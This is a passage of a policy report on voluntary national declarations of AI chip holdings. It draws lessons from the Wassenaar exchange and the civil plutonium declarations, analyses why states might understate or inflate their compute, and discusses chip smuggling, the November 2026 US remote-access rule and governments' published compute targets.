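Supplier states could adapt the individual refusal notice to AI chips with few changes. Smugglers often work through trading companies, and a company that is refused a licence in one country can apply in another. No government would publish its suspicions about a named company, which might be innocent and might sue, but it could share them with licensing officers elsewhere. The notice should also give the chip model and any serial numbers. The 60-day limit is too long for goods that a buyer can resell in weeks, and a limit of a few working days would be more useful.

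Confidentiality also protects information that a government can't easily make public, such as a company's customers or the location of a military data centre. A state might tell a few partners that it has 15,000 chips at a named site but publish only a national total.

However, the secrecy of the Wassenaar exchange prevents researchers from comparing exporters' and importers' returns, which they can do with the UN Register. Even the members can't make this comparison, because the buyers are outside the group and file nothing. Secrecy also spares members public embarrassment when their returns are late or incomplete. A chip exchange could reduce both problems by including importers and publishing each year which members had reported on time.

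Membership is a bigger difficulty than secrecy. China applied to join in the 2000s, but SIPRI reports that the application stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record, and that China then lost interest. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, is not a member either. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also not members, although both signed the San Francisco Declaration on the AI supply chain in November. A new group based on that declaration would avoid Russia's veto and include some trading hubs, but it would still lack China and Taiwan. SIPRI notes that earlier proposals for alternatives to the existing groups gained little support.

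Chinese officials would have good reason to see such a group as part of the American export controls. Its members would share information about what Chinese companies were trying to buy, and China would learn nothing about the members' chips in return. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but an exchange on the Wassenaar model would not count it, because the rules cover only sales to non-members, not what members hold or trade with each other.

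SIPRI suggests that the members review China's application, but acknowledges that this is very difficult at present. Admission would give China a say in the control lists, but also a veto over them and access to notices about the middlemen Chinese buyers use in other countries. American officials who want to slow China's acquisition of chips would be unlikely to accept that.

Countries can also exchange information in confidence without forming a suppliers' club. Washington and Beijing could exchange figures for installed chips and large data centres, as Washington and Moscow once did with the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, while suppliers shared their export refusals through a separate system. Combining the two would probably damage both, because China would not declare its holdings to a group that could use the figures to tighten export controls, and suppliers would not share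 their suspicions about smugglers with the country receiving the chips.

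## What have voluntary plutonium declarations revealed?

In 1997 nine states agreed to publish their civil plutonium stocks every year. Eight still do, but China has filed nothing for any year after 2016. The returns show that the stock has roughly doubled since 1996, and they are sometimes detailed enough for outsiders to trace a single shipment. International inspectors cover only about two-fifths of the declared plutonium, so outsiders have to rely on the states' own figures for the rest. A similar system for AI chips would be easy to run, but chips become obsolete within years, belong mostly to companies and have no clear civil category.

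### Why nine states agreed to publish

Reactors create plutonium in their uranium fuel. Reprocessing plants can separate it from the spent fuel, and a state can then use it in new reactor fuel or weapons without enriching it.

The nine countries with the largest civil plutonium stocks began meeting at the IAEA in December 1992, according to *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)*, a 2004 study by the Washington research institute ISIS, later revised with data up to 2008. They were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. Civil stocks were growing, and the countries expected dismantled nuclear weapons to add much more plutonium. They decided to agree on rules among themselves instead of letting the IAEA mediate.

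Each state sent the IAEA a diplomatic note with the same guidelines attached, and the agency circulated them as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998). The IAEA also publishes the states' annual declarations, but the guidelines give it no power to check them. Before a shipment of separated plutonium, the guidelines call for the exporting and receiving governments to discuss it, taking into account, among other things, what the recipient has published about its stock.

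### What counts as civil plutonium?

The guidelines cover separated plutonium in peaceful use, including plutonium in unused reactor fuel. They exempt gram quantities, plutonium in instruments and plutonium that is mainly the isotope plutonium-238. They also cover military plutonium once its government designates it as no longer needed for defence.

Governments apply that last rule differently. China and Russia promised to count former military plutonium only after they had transferred it to peaceful uses. Russia's civil figure therefore leaves out 25 tonnes of plutonium from weapons, which Russia pledged in a 2010 agreement with the United States not to use for military purposes. The United States declares its surplus military plutonium before any such transfer. Its declaration for 2024 listed 44.8 of 49.4 tonnes as "held elsewhere", and most of that is probably still in weapon components,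 according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

### Japan's return for 2025

The form has four lines for plutonium in the country, rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms, and three notes on foreign-owned plutonium, plutonium held abroad and plutonium in transit. A separate table, which China never promised to fill in, is for estimates of the plutonium in spent fuel to the nearest tonne.

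A rounding error of 50 kilograms could leave enough plutonium for six nuclear explosives unreported, since the IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone could make one.

Japan's latest figures come from the Office for Atomic Energy Policy's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026):

| Tonnes of plutonium | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separated, in stores at reprocessing plants | 3.8 | 3.8 |
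| In the course of being made into fuel | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| In finished but unused fuel | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Separated, held elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Belonging to foreign bodies* | 0 | 0 |
| *Held in other countries* | 35.8 | 34.5 |
| *In international shipment* | 0 | 0 |
| In spent fuel at reactors | 164 | 175 |
| In spent fuel at reprocessing plants | 27 | 27 |
| In spent fuel elsewhere | Under 0.5 | Under 0.5 |

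Between the two years Japan's domestic stock grew by 1.3 tonnes, or 15 per cent, probably because Japan had fuel made abroad and shipped home. Its stock abroad fell by the same amount, and all the growth at home was in finished fuel. A reader who saw only the domestic figures might conclude instead that Japan had separated more plutonium.

The Office for Atomic Energy Policy confirms this in its longer national report, which is more detailed than the guidelines require. In 2025 a shipment from France brought fuel containing 1,283 kilograms of plutonium for two reactors at Takahama. Japan's stock in France fell by 1,291 kilograms, with radioactive decay and other small changes accounting for the 8-kilogram difference.

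The form shows only net changes. If Japan had separated half a tonne of plutonium and its reactors had used half a tonne, the domestic total would have stayed the same. The form also doesn't record the reason for the 11-tonne rise in spent fuel at reactors, which could come from newly discharged fuel, a revised estimate or both.

Changes in one country's stock can also be compared with transfers from other countries. The American stock rose by 0.4 tonnes in 2016, and the United States said it had accepted material from other nations. IPFM's *2016 civilian plutonium reports submitted to IAEA* (2017) links the rise to 331 kilograms from Japan, about 30 from Germany and 18 from Switzerland. The total is about 379 kilograms, which rounds to 0.4 tonnes.

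### Who holds how much, and who checks?

The eight states declared about 379 tonnes of plutonium for the end of 2024. The table combines their figures with IPFM's account of what international inspectors cover.

| State | Tonnes in the country | Of which foreign-owned | Under international inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 140.9 | 24.1 | The foreign-owned part |
| France | 113.7 | 14.45 | All |
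| Russia | 66.1 | None listed | None |
| United States | 49.4 | 0 | About 3 tonnes |
| Japan | 8.6 | 0 | All |
| Belgium, Germany, Switzerland | Close to zero | None listed | All |
| China | No return | – | – |

Japan owned a further 35.8 tonnes of plutonium in Britain and France. Britain and France report how much foreign plutonium they store, so outsiders can partly check Japan's figure. According to IPFM, 21.7 tonnes of the foreign plutonium in Britain is Japanese and 1.6 tonnes is Italian, which leaves about 0.8 tonnes for other owners.

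The returns show little success in balancing the supply of plutonium with demand, which was one aim of the guidelines. ISIS put the total, excluding the American stock, at 256 tonnes at the end of 2008, up 95 tonnes since 1996. The total for 2024 on the same basis is about 329 tonnes. Russia accounts for some of the recent growth. It declared 59.0 tonnes for 2017, according to IPFM's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018), and 66.1 tonnes for 2024. France added more, as its own stock rose from 65.4 tonnes at the end of 2016 to 99.25 tonnes at the end of 2024.

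*Inspected stocks.* As a state without nuclear weapons, Japan must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. In June 2026 the agency reported that it had found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity there in 2025. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, carries out the inspections in France. About 146 tonnes of the declared plutonium is under IAEA or Euratom inspection.

The other 232 tonnes are essentially what Britain, Russia and the United States own. These states have committed not to use the material for weapons, but no international inspector confirms the amount. Britain's own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, oversees British operators, so the British figure is more than a ministry's estimate.

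Pledges can also lapse. Russia suspended the 2010 agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). IPFM still counts the 25 tonnes as unavailable for weapons, but its estimates are for the beginning of 2025, before Russia left.

### China stops filing

China's last declaration reported 40.9 kilograms of plutonium as of 31 December 2016. Its diplomats sent the figures to the IAEA on 18 September 2017, and the agency circulated them a month later as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). IPFM found that, as of 2 March 2026, China had filed nothing for 2017 to 2024, and the Japanese government's table for the end of 2024 lists China's stock as "Unreported".

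Outsiders took time to recognise that China had stopped declaring its plutonium, because a missing declaration was not unusual. ISIS lists no Chinese declaration for 1997 or 1999, and the one for 2008 was late.

Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly explained the decision. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary, suit national conditions and take each country's security into account. That position would permit a state to stop filing, but it is a general principle about nuclear weapons, not a stated reason for withholding civil figures.

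Foreign analysts connect China's silence with its breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery*, from 2021, reports that outsiders could not tell whether the reactors were purely civilian or also meant for the nuclear arsenal. China had not entered them in the IAEA's reactor database either. The timing fits this suspicion, since China had little to hide when it held 40.9 kilograms of plutonium and may have had more once it was about to produce tonnes. But the timing would also fit if China simply no longer wanted to publish nuclear data while its relations with Washington worsened.

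China's civil plutonium could matter considerably for its military. IPFM estimates that China has about 3 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons, so one tonne from the civil programme would increase that stock by about a third.

Other governments have had few ways to respond, because China broke no treaty. In 2023, the G7 leaders called on states to keep reporting their civil plutonium to the IAEA. Researchers have turned to other evidence. For example, an analyst at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan has estimated China's holdings partly from satellite images.

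### Gaps and corrections

Several declarations have been incomplete for reasons other than secrecy. Germany has never declared the plutonium it holds abroad, including in its declaration for 2024, though IPFM says the amount is probably less than a tonne. ISIS attributed the omission to a lack of central accounting and thought that neither the German nor the Swiss government knew how much plutonium its power companies held overseas.

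From 2006, Japan reported only the *fissile* isotopes (those that split most easily in a reactor) in its plutonium held abroad. Its declaration for 2008 therefore listed 25.2 tonnes, while ISIS estimated the total at about 38 tonnes. Readers who missed the change would have thought that a third of the stock had disappeared. Japan has since resumed reporting the total.

Another gap in Japan's declarations came to light in 2014. Two earlier declarations had left out about 640 kilograms of plutonium in fuel that the operator had loaded into an idle reactor and later removed unused, because officials had treated loaded fuel as already in use. Japan's version of the form now explicitly includes fuel "loaded into a reactor core prior to use", wording that is not in the 1997 original.

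The guidelines have no procedure for disputing or correcting a figure, but each return repeats the previous year's numbers in brackets, so readers can spot a revision. The repeated numbers can also partly make up for a missing return, as when the United States filed none for 2023 but included some figures for that year in its 2024 return.

A government can also follow the form while telling the public less than before. In *Reference Material*, an article for a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, Matsukubo complains that since the figures for the end of 2022, Japan has reported the stocks of its two reprocessing operators together and no longer gives details for each facility.

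Some states report more than the guidelines require. In 1997, six of the nine states (all except China, Japan and Russia) said that highly enriched uranium, the other main weapon material, needed similar rules. No common rules followed, but Britain, France and Germany now include their civil highly enriched uranium in their plutonium declarations.

### Would the same return work for chips?

Only nine countries agreed to declare their plutonium, so a missing declaration is easy to notice. It would be much harder to notice among the UN's military spending reports, which 127 members did not submit in 2025. Declarations of AI chips by the ten or so governments with the most compute would have the same advantage as the plutonium declarations. But even a small missing stock can matter. China's last declared figure was about 0.01 per cent of today's total, so the total barely changed when China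 stopped declaring, but other governments could no longer follow the trend that interested them most.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, and an owner could not attribute thousands of missing chips to measurement error. Plutonium powder sticks to equipment, and instruments have limited accuracy, so even Japan's inspected accounts do not balance exactly. In 2025 the measured stock at its reprocessing plants was 3.2 kilograms less than the recorded stock.

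*Ageing.* Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,110 years. Plutonium-241, about 12 per cent of newly separated reactor plutonium, has a half-life of 14.35 years, according to Matsukubo. A fresh stock of 100 tonnes would therefore lose about 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the first year, a loss analysts can calculate in advance.

Nobody can calculate chip retirements in the same way. Suppose Varland, the invented country from earlier examples, declares 220,000 chips at the end of 2026, including those not yet installed, and 300,000 a year later, while exporters record 110,000 deliveries. The stock should have reached 330,000, so 30,000 chips are missing. They may have been scrapped or exported, or they may be in a secret data centre. To narrow this down, the return would need to list the chips retired during the year, by model.

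Delay would also do more harm in declarations of chips than in declarations of plutonium, because the figures would go out of date faster. In November 2025 a British minister who was asked for the current plutonium stock gave the figure for the end of 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Plutonium* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record. That did little harm, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom* later gave the same total, 140.9 tonnes. At the growth rate assumed earlier for Varland, a chip stock would have grown to more than five times its size in the same 22 months.

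Rules for declaring AI compute would also become outdated. The nine states revised one paragraph on the physical protection of plutonium through notes sent between January 2007 and October 2008, and the IAEA published the change in August 2009. A list of AI chips that took as long to update would miss a whole generation of hardware.

Most separated plutonium is held in a few large stores. In Britain 98 per cent is at reprocessing plants, so the government needs figures from very few operators. Chips are spread over far more sites and belong mostly to companies, many of them foreign. Germany's government could not keep track of its power companies' plutonium abroad and left that figure out. A government in that position would also struggle to track the chips its companies rent abroad by the hour.

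The guidelines can cover only civil plutonium because a government can set plutonium aside for peaceful use and inspectors can check whether it stays there. But the same AI chip can run a shopping assistant in the morning and a military model in the afternoon. If states declared only "civil" chips, a government could declare fewer chips just by relabelling a data centre as military. A chip declaration should therefore count every AI chip in the country, whatever its use.

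## Why would a state understate or inflate its compute?

A state might understate its compute to hide chips that its companies obtained in violation of export controls, to avoid provoking a rival, or to protect its data centres from attack. It might overstate the figure to attract investors, deter rivals or gain influence in negotiations, and officials with targets to meet might inflate it without their government's knowledge. Many governments would have reasons to do both, because investors and foreign licensing officers read the same numbers. Under an American rule of November 2026, overseas data centres stand to lose by keeping quiet about their Chinese customers, but if they answer honestly, they may now lose those customers or reveal past business that US officials consider illegal.

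### Reasons to understate

*Smuggled chips* are the most obvious reason to understate compute. A complete count of the chips in China would show US officials roughly how many had got past their export controls. If the count broke chips down by model, listing Nvidia's Blackwell chips would amount to admitting that smuggled chips were in the country, because the United States does not allow companies to sell them to China. A government might prefer to leave them out even if it had no part in the smuggling.

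A state may also understate its compute to avoid provoking a rival. Suppose there are two invented countries, Corvia and Varland, and Corvia has 300,000 chips and wants to stay 50 per cent ahead of Varland. If Varland declares 200,000 chips, Corvia already has the lead it wants. If Varland declares its true stock of 260,000, Corvia orders another 90,000. A rival that controls the supply of chips can also respond by tightening export controls.

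*Fear of attack* gives a state a reason to conceal where its chips are. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Leaving sites out of a declaration protects them only a little, because an attacker can find most large data centres on a map. Hiding which building serves the armed forces is more useful.

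Finally, a state that plans to use its compute against a rival may want *surprise*, so that the rival has no time to prepare.

### Reasons to inflate

Governments compete for data-centre investment, and a country that appears to have a large AI industry will probably attract more of it. In Malaysia, data centres accounted for 35 per cent of the investment approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

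A large figure may also bring influence. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for using it. If other governments believe this, a state could gain weight in negotiations by claiming compute it doesn't have.

Exaggerating a capability can deter a rival, but it can also push the rival to build more. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to launch, but the boasts contributed to American fears of a "missile gap", and the United States built far more missiles of its own.

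Local officials sometimes mislead their own government. If a province rewards its officials for the capacity they build, those officials have a reason to count unfinished data halls and idle machines, and the ministry that adds up their reports may pass on an inflated total in good faith.

### One figure, several audiences

Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq's government had two audiences. Saddam Hussein needed the United States and the United Nations to believe that he had given up his chemical and biological weapons, as he largely had. But American investigators concluded after the war that he also wanted Iran to think he might still have some. His ambiguity may have helped deter Iran, but it made his denials less credible in Washington.

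China could face a similar conflict over compute. Declaring many domestic chips would please the public and support the argument that US export controls have failed, but declaring many American ones would suggest that the controls needed tightening. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as they tried to build up their own supply, The Straits Times reported. He thought the companies were probably many years behind. To contradict him, Chinese officials would have to publish production figures, which would also help the United States decide what to restrict next.

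A host country has to please investors and the country that supplies its chips. Varland might tell investors that it has "capacity for 300,000 chips" and tell Corvia's licensing officers that it has 200,000 installed. Both statements could be true. A public declaration with fixed definitions would make this harder, but if declarations were confidential, a dishonest government could give each audience a different number.

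### When does a false figure pay?

A simple condition shows when a state would gain from a false declaration. Let *B* be its gain if nobody exposes the falsehood, *C* its loss if somebody does, and *d* the chance of exposure. Both the gain and the loss are relative to what an honest declaration would bring. Lying then pays on average if

(1 − d) × B > d × C

which is the same as d < B / (B + C).

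Suppose Varland leaves 60,000 chips out of its declaration. If the omission stays secret, Varland avoids tighter export controls and saves $600 million. If it is discovered, Varland loses chip supplies and investment worth $2.4 billion.

| Chance of exposure | Expected gain ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) | Net result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 540 | 240 | +300 |
| 20% | 480 | 480 | 0 |
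| 30% | 420 | 720 | −300 |

Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. This threshold assumes that exposure would bring a heavy loss, but a voluntary declaration has no agreed penalties. If exposure brought only embarrassment and a few cancelled contracts, together costing the state $150 million, lying would pay until the chance of exposure reached 80 per cent.

Under a voluntary scheme, a state can also stay silent. Suppose silence would bring Varland $200 million of the $600 million, because Corvia would suspect something but could not be sure. With the heavy penalty, lying would be the best choice only if the chance of exposure was below about 13 per cent. This may help explain why the older voluntary schemes have so many missing entries, since silence leaves no false number to expose. China, for instance, stopped filing plutonium returns, and it once entered "not declared"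 for its missile sales to Pakistan.

Each false declaration adds to the risk of exposure. A 10 per cent chance each year becomes a 41 per cent chance over five years, though the state keeps whatever it gained before it was caught. The formula also assumes that officials know the chance of exposure and can assign a value to national security. A government that believed its survival was at stake might lie even if it would probably be caught.

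### Strong states that pretend to be weak

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) shows that a strong state can gain by looking weak if the two sides might end up fighting and its rival would prepare harder once it knew the state's strength. In most theories of crisis bargaining, by contrast, a strong state wants to prove its strength so that its rival will offer better terms.

Suppose Varland and Corvia dispute something worth 100. If Varland reveals its strength, Corvia prepares for war and offers 60 to avoid it. If Varland hides its strength, Corvia prepares less and offers only 40, but Varland can refuse and fight a less prepared opponent, which brings it 65 on average after subtracting its losses in the war. Varland therefore does better by hiding its strength. If Corvia could not prepare in time whatever it learned, Varland could get 65 by fighting even after revealing its strength. It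 would then do better to reveal it, because Corvia would have reason to offer at least 65 to avoid the war.

Slantchev's main historical example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. By late November, China had secretly moved about 300,000 troops into Korea, but American intelligence put the number well below 100,000. The American command went ahead with its offensive and suffered a severe defeat. Concealing the troops gave China a military advantage, but it meant China could not use them to deter the offensive.

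A state's incentive to hide its compute depends largely on how fast a rival can respond. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and American companies are already building quickly, so an honest Chinese figure might change their plans very little. But the United States can change its export controls within days. By Slantchev's logic, China therefore has more reason to hide its American chips than its domestic ones, because the United States can cut off the supply. China can also respond quickly by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in October 2025 after the United States extended its controls, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

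The theory applies less well to peaceful competition, where there may never be a battle in which surprise would help. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, point out that states sometimes disclose secret capabilities to influence a rival, and argue that the choice to disclose depends partly on how easily the rival could counter those capabilities. A government might therefore announce its total compute but say nothing about a cluster reserved for cyber operations.

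### When openness invites attack

Slantchev's strong state hides its strength to win a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) explains why a state that would prefer an agreement may also resist disclosure. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should be able to save money by agreeing on fewer weapons. But each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other isn't cheating, and the same information may show where those forces are weak or how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to reveal cheating and low enough to leave both sides secure, and often no such level exists.

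Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. By their count, these cases make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had reason to fear inspectors because what they learned about a site could help American planners bomb it.

The argument assumes that a state can't disclose the information needed to detect cheating without also helping an attacker. For compute, this depends on what the state declares. Varland's national total of 200,000 chips is of no use to an attacker, but other states can hardly check it. A list of buildings, with the number of chips in each, would be much easier to check but also much more useful to an attacker.

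There are some grounds for optimism. Satellites can already photograph large data centres, so declaring their locations reveals less than declaring the location of a hidden missile would. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged nuclear base locations, which suggests that even bitter rivals can sometimes agree on an acceptable level of openness. Researchers also hope to build checks that would confirm how a chip is being used without revealing the model or its data.

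*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that closer inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI chips have both properties. A voluntary declaration involves no inspectors, so it avoids this exposure but also lacks the assurance that inspections would provide.

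### How many chips are missing?

Estimates of China's smuggled chips show how much a false declaration could hide. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

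The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware that has ended up in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. That could be about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the faster B200s, equivalent to between 2.1 and 3.4 million H100s. The upper figure would exceed some estimates of all the compute in China. SemiAnalysis has not published the number or models of the chips, so its estimate is hard to assess.

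A state that wants to lie consistently about its compute has to control all its own statistics, including trade records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two countries may classify some shipments differently, so the gap isn't proof of smuggling. But if the larger figure is right, Chinese customs officers truthfully recorded goods that their government might have had reason to conceal.

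Even the seller may not know where its chips are. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the countries that host Megaspeed's chips had declared their holdings from import records, they would have counted all 136,000, wherever the chips were.

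### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. In January 2025 the American executive Alexandr Wang said he understood that the company had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but its figure covered several related chips, including the H800 and the weaker H20.

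These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek reported the number of chips used for one training run, while the Americans estimated how many the company could use in total. A state declaring its compute would have to specify which of the two it was reporting. The low figure also helped DeepSeek by making its engineers look remarkably efficient and drawing less attention to how it got its chips.

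DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was open about hardware when he had less to lose. In a 2023 interview, he described how his investment firm, High-Flyer, went from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

More recently, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers and found signs that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that this doesn't prove a violation, since the developers may have rented the chips abroad. It also doesn't show how many chips they used.

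### Idle chips and unfinished buildings

China may also have a lot of idle compute. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and companies had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, but only about 150 were known to be running by the end of 2024. Some of the others were presumably still under construction.

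Idle chips make it harder to decide what an honest total would be. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, estimates China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up the supply of chips, and about 2.8 million by working backwards from the demand for AI. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand estimate assumes that about 20 per cent of installed chips are running at any moment. That figure comes from conversations and could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. If nothing else changed, 10 per cent would raise the demand estimate to 5.6 million and 30 per cent would lower it to 1.9 million.

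A government could inflate or understate its compute using only accurate figures. It would count all its installed chips if it wanted to impress, or stress how few were running if it wanted to look harmless.

Announcements create even more room for exaggeration. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. A declaration of installed chips would have included none of those chips at the time. In Malaysia, 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating by November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia also intends to charge operators for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use, which would give them a reason to be more realistic about their plans.

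### What the November 2026 rule changed

The United States had long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which most of the industry thought was legal. As of November 2026, rented chips made up roughly a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

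*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counting linked sites. That is about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, but exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

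For data centres, the biggest change is that withholding information about their customers can now put their supply of chips at risk. A supplier must be able to show how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. A data centre without large Chinese customers can therefore keep its supply by disclosing it, but one with such customers must apply for a licence, which BIS will grant or refuse case by case.

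The rule also makes it risky for operators to disclose past contracts. BIS maintains that its controls have barred such rentals since 2023, so an operator that reveals its old contracts might be admitting to violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Until a court or the bureau settles the question, lawyers will probably advise their clients to disclose as little as possible about those years.

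*Chinese companies* now have less to gain from disclosure. A company that named its foreign data centres used to risk little more than bad publicity, but now it would show US officials which suppliers to investigate. Disclosure could still benefit a company that expected a licence or used the chips only for recommendation systems. The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting there has less reason to hide it, although ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this.

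*Host states* have more reason to collect honest data. Chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, in which case the exporter must file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, except for approved parties. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

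Suppose Varland earns $300 million from data centres that secretly serve restricted customers, and would lose $3 billion in chips and trade if Washington discovered and punished this. By the condition above, concealment would pay only if the chance of exposure was below 9 per cent. But if Washington punished only one in five of the cases it discovered, the expected loss from exposure would fall to $600 million, and concealment would pay at any chance of exposure below 33 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, so some governments may see their own risk as closer to the second case.

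Malaysia was already moving towards more disclosure. A week before the rule took effect, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations and number of AI chips, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He also said there were no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. After the rule took effect, he told a newspaper that the relevant agencies were checking the company and referred questions about a police investigation to another minister. The rule may have contributed to this change, but so may the wider scandal growing around Megaspeed at the time.

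Johari later narrowed the disclosure plan to chips under US export controls, The Straits Times reported. That would satisfy Washington, but a national total based on those records would omit Chinese chips, so Malaysia's declaration would understate its compute without anyone lying. Johari's ministry also had no details yet about operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted in the same article found this understandable because operators had not had to disclose their customers before, and most had promised them confidentiality. He recommended giving operators a secure and confidential way to report.

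China's government would now find it awkward to declare its compute, whichever way it counted. If it counted the chips its companies control, it would have to include those they rent abroad, and the United States is trying to cut off that access. If it counted only the chips on its territory, it could leave out the rented ones, but an honest total would include chips smuggled into the country.

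## Do published compute targets already serve as declarations?

Published figures already provide some of the information a declaration would. China announces a national total several times a year, India counts the AI chips in a subsidised programme, and the British government has told Parliament how much public AI computing it wants by 2030. But some of these statements count chips that companies have only promised to supply, and most leave out the numerical precision or the chip model. For instance, China's national total is almost the same number as the planned speed of two American supercomputers, but it probably represents about nine times as much computing power.

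### What have governments published?

The table uses the units the governments or their suppliers chose. One exaflops (EFLOPS) is 10^18 operations a second. The rows for the EU, South Korea, Japan and the United States come from announcements in 2024 and 2025, and the sponsors may have changed their plans since.

| Place | Figure | Date | Status | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,592 EFLOPS | September 2026 | Installed | Not stated |
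| China | About 10,000 EFLOPS | For 2030 | Forecast | Not stated |
| India | Over 45,000 AI chips | June 2026 | "Onboarded" | Private providers |
| India | One system of about 1.1 EFLOPS | August 2026 | Ordered | The government |
| United Kingdom | 21 "AI ExaFLOPS" | 2025 | Installed | Universities, with public money |
| United Kingdom | 420 "AI ExaFLOPS" | For 2030 | Target | Public bodies, and cloud companies for any rented part |
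| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | 2025 | Target | Public-private consortia |
| South Korea | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips | October 2025 | Supply plan | About 50,000 for the government, the rest for large companies |
| Japan | 6,128 H200 chips in the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | January 2025 | Installed | A national research institute |
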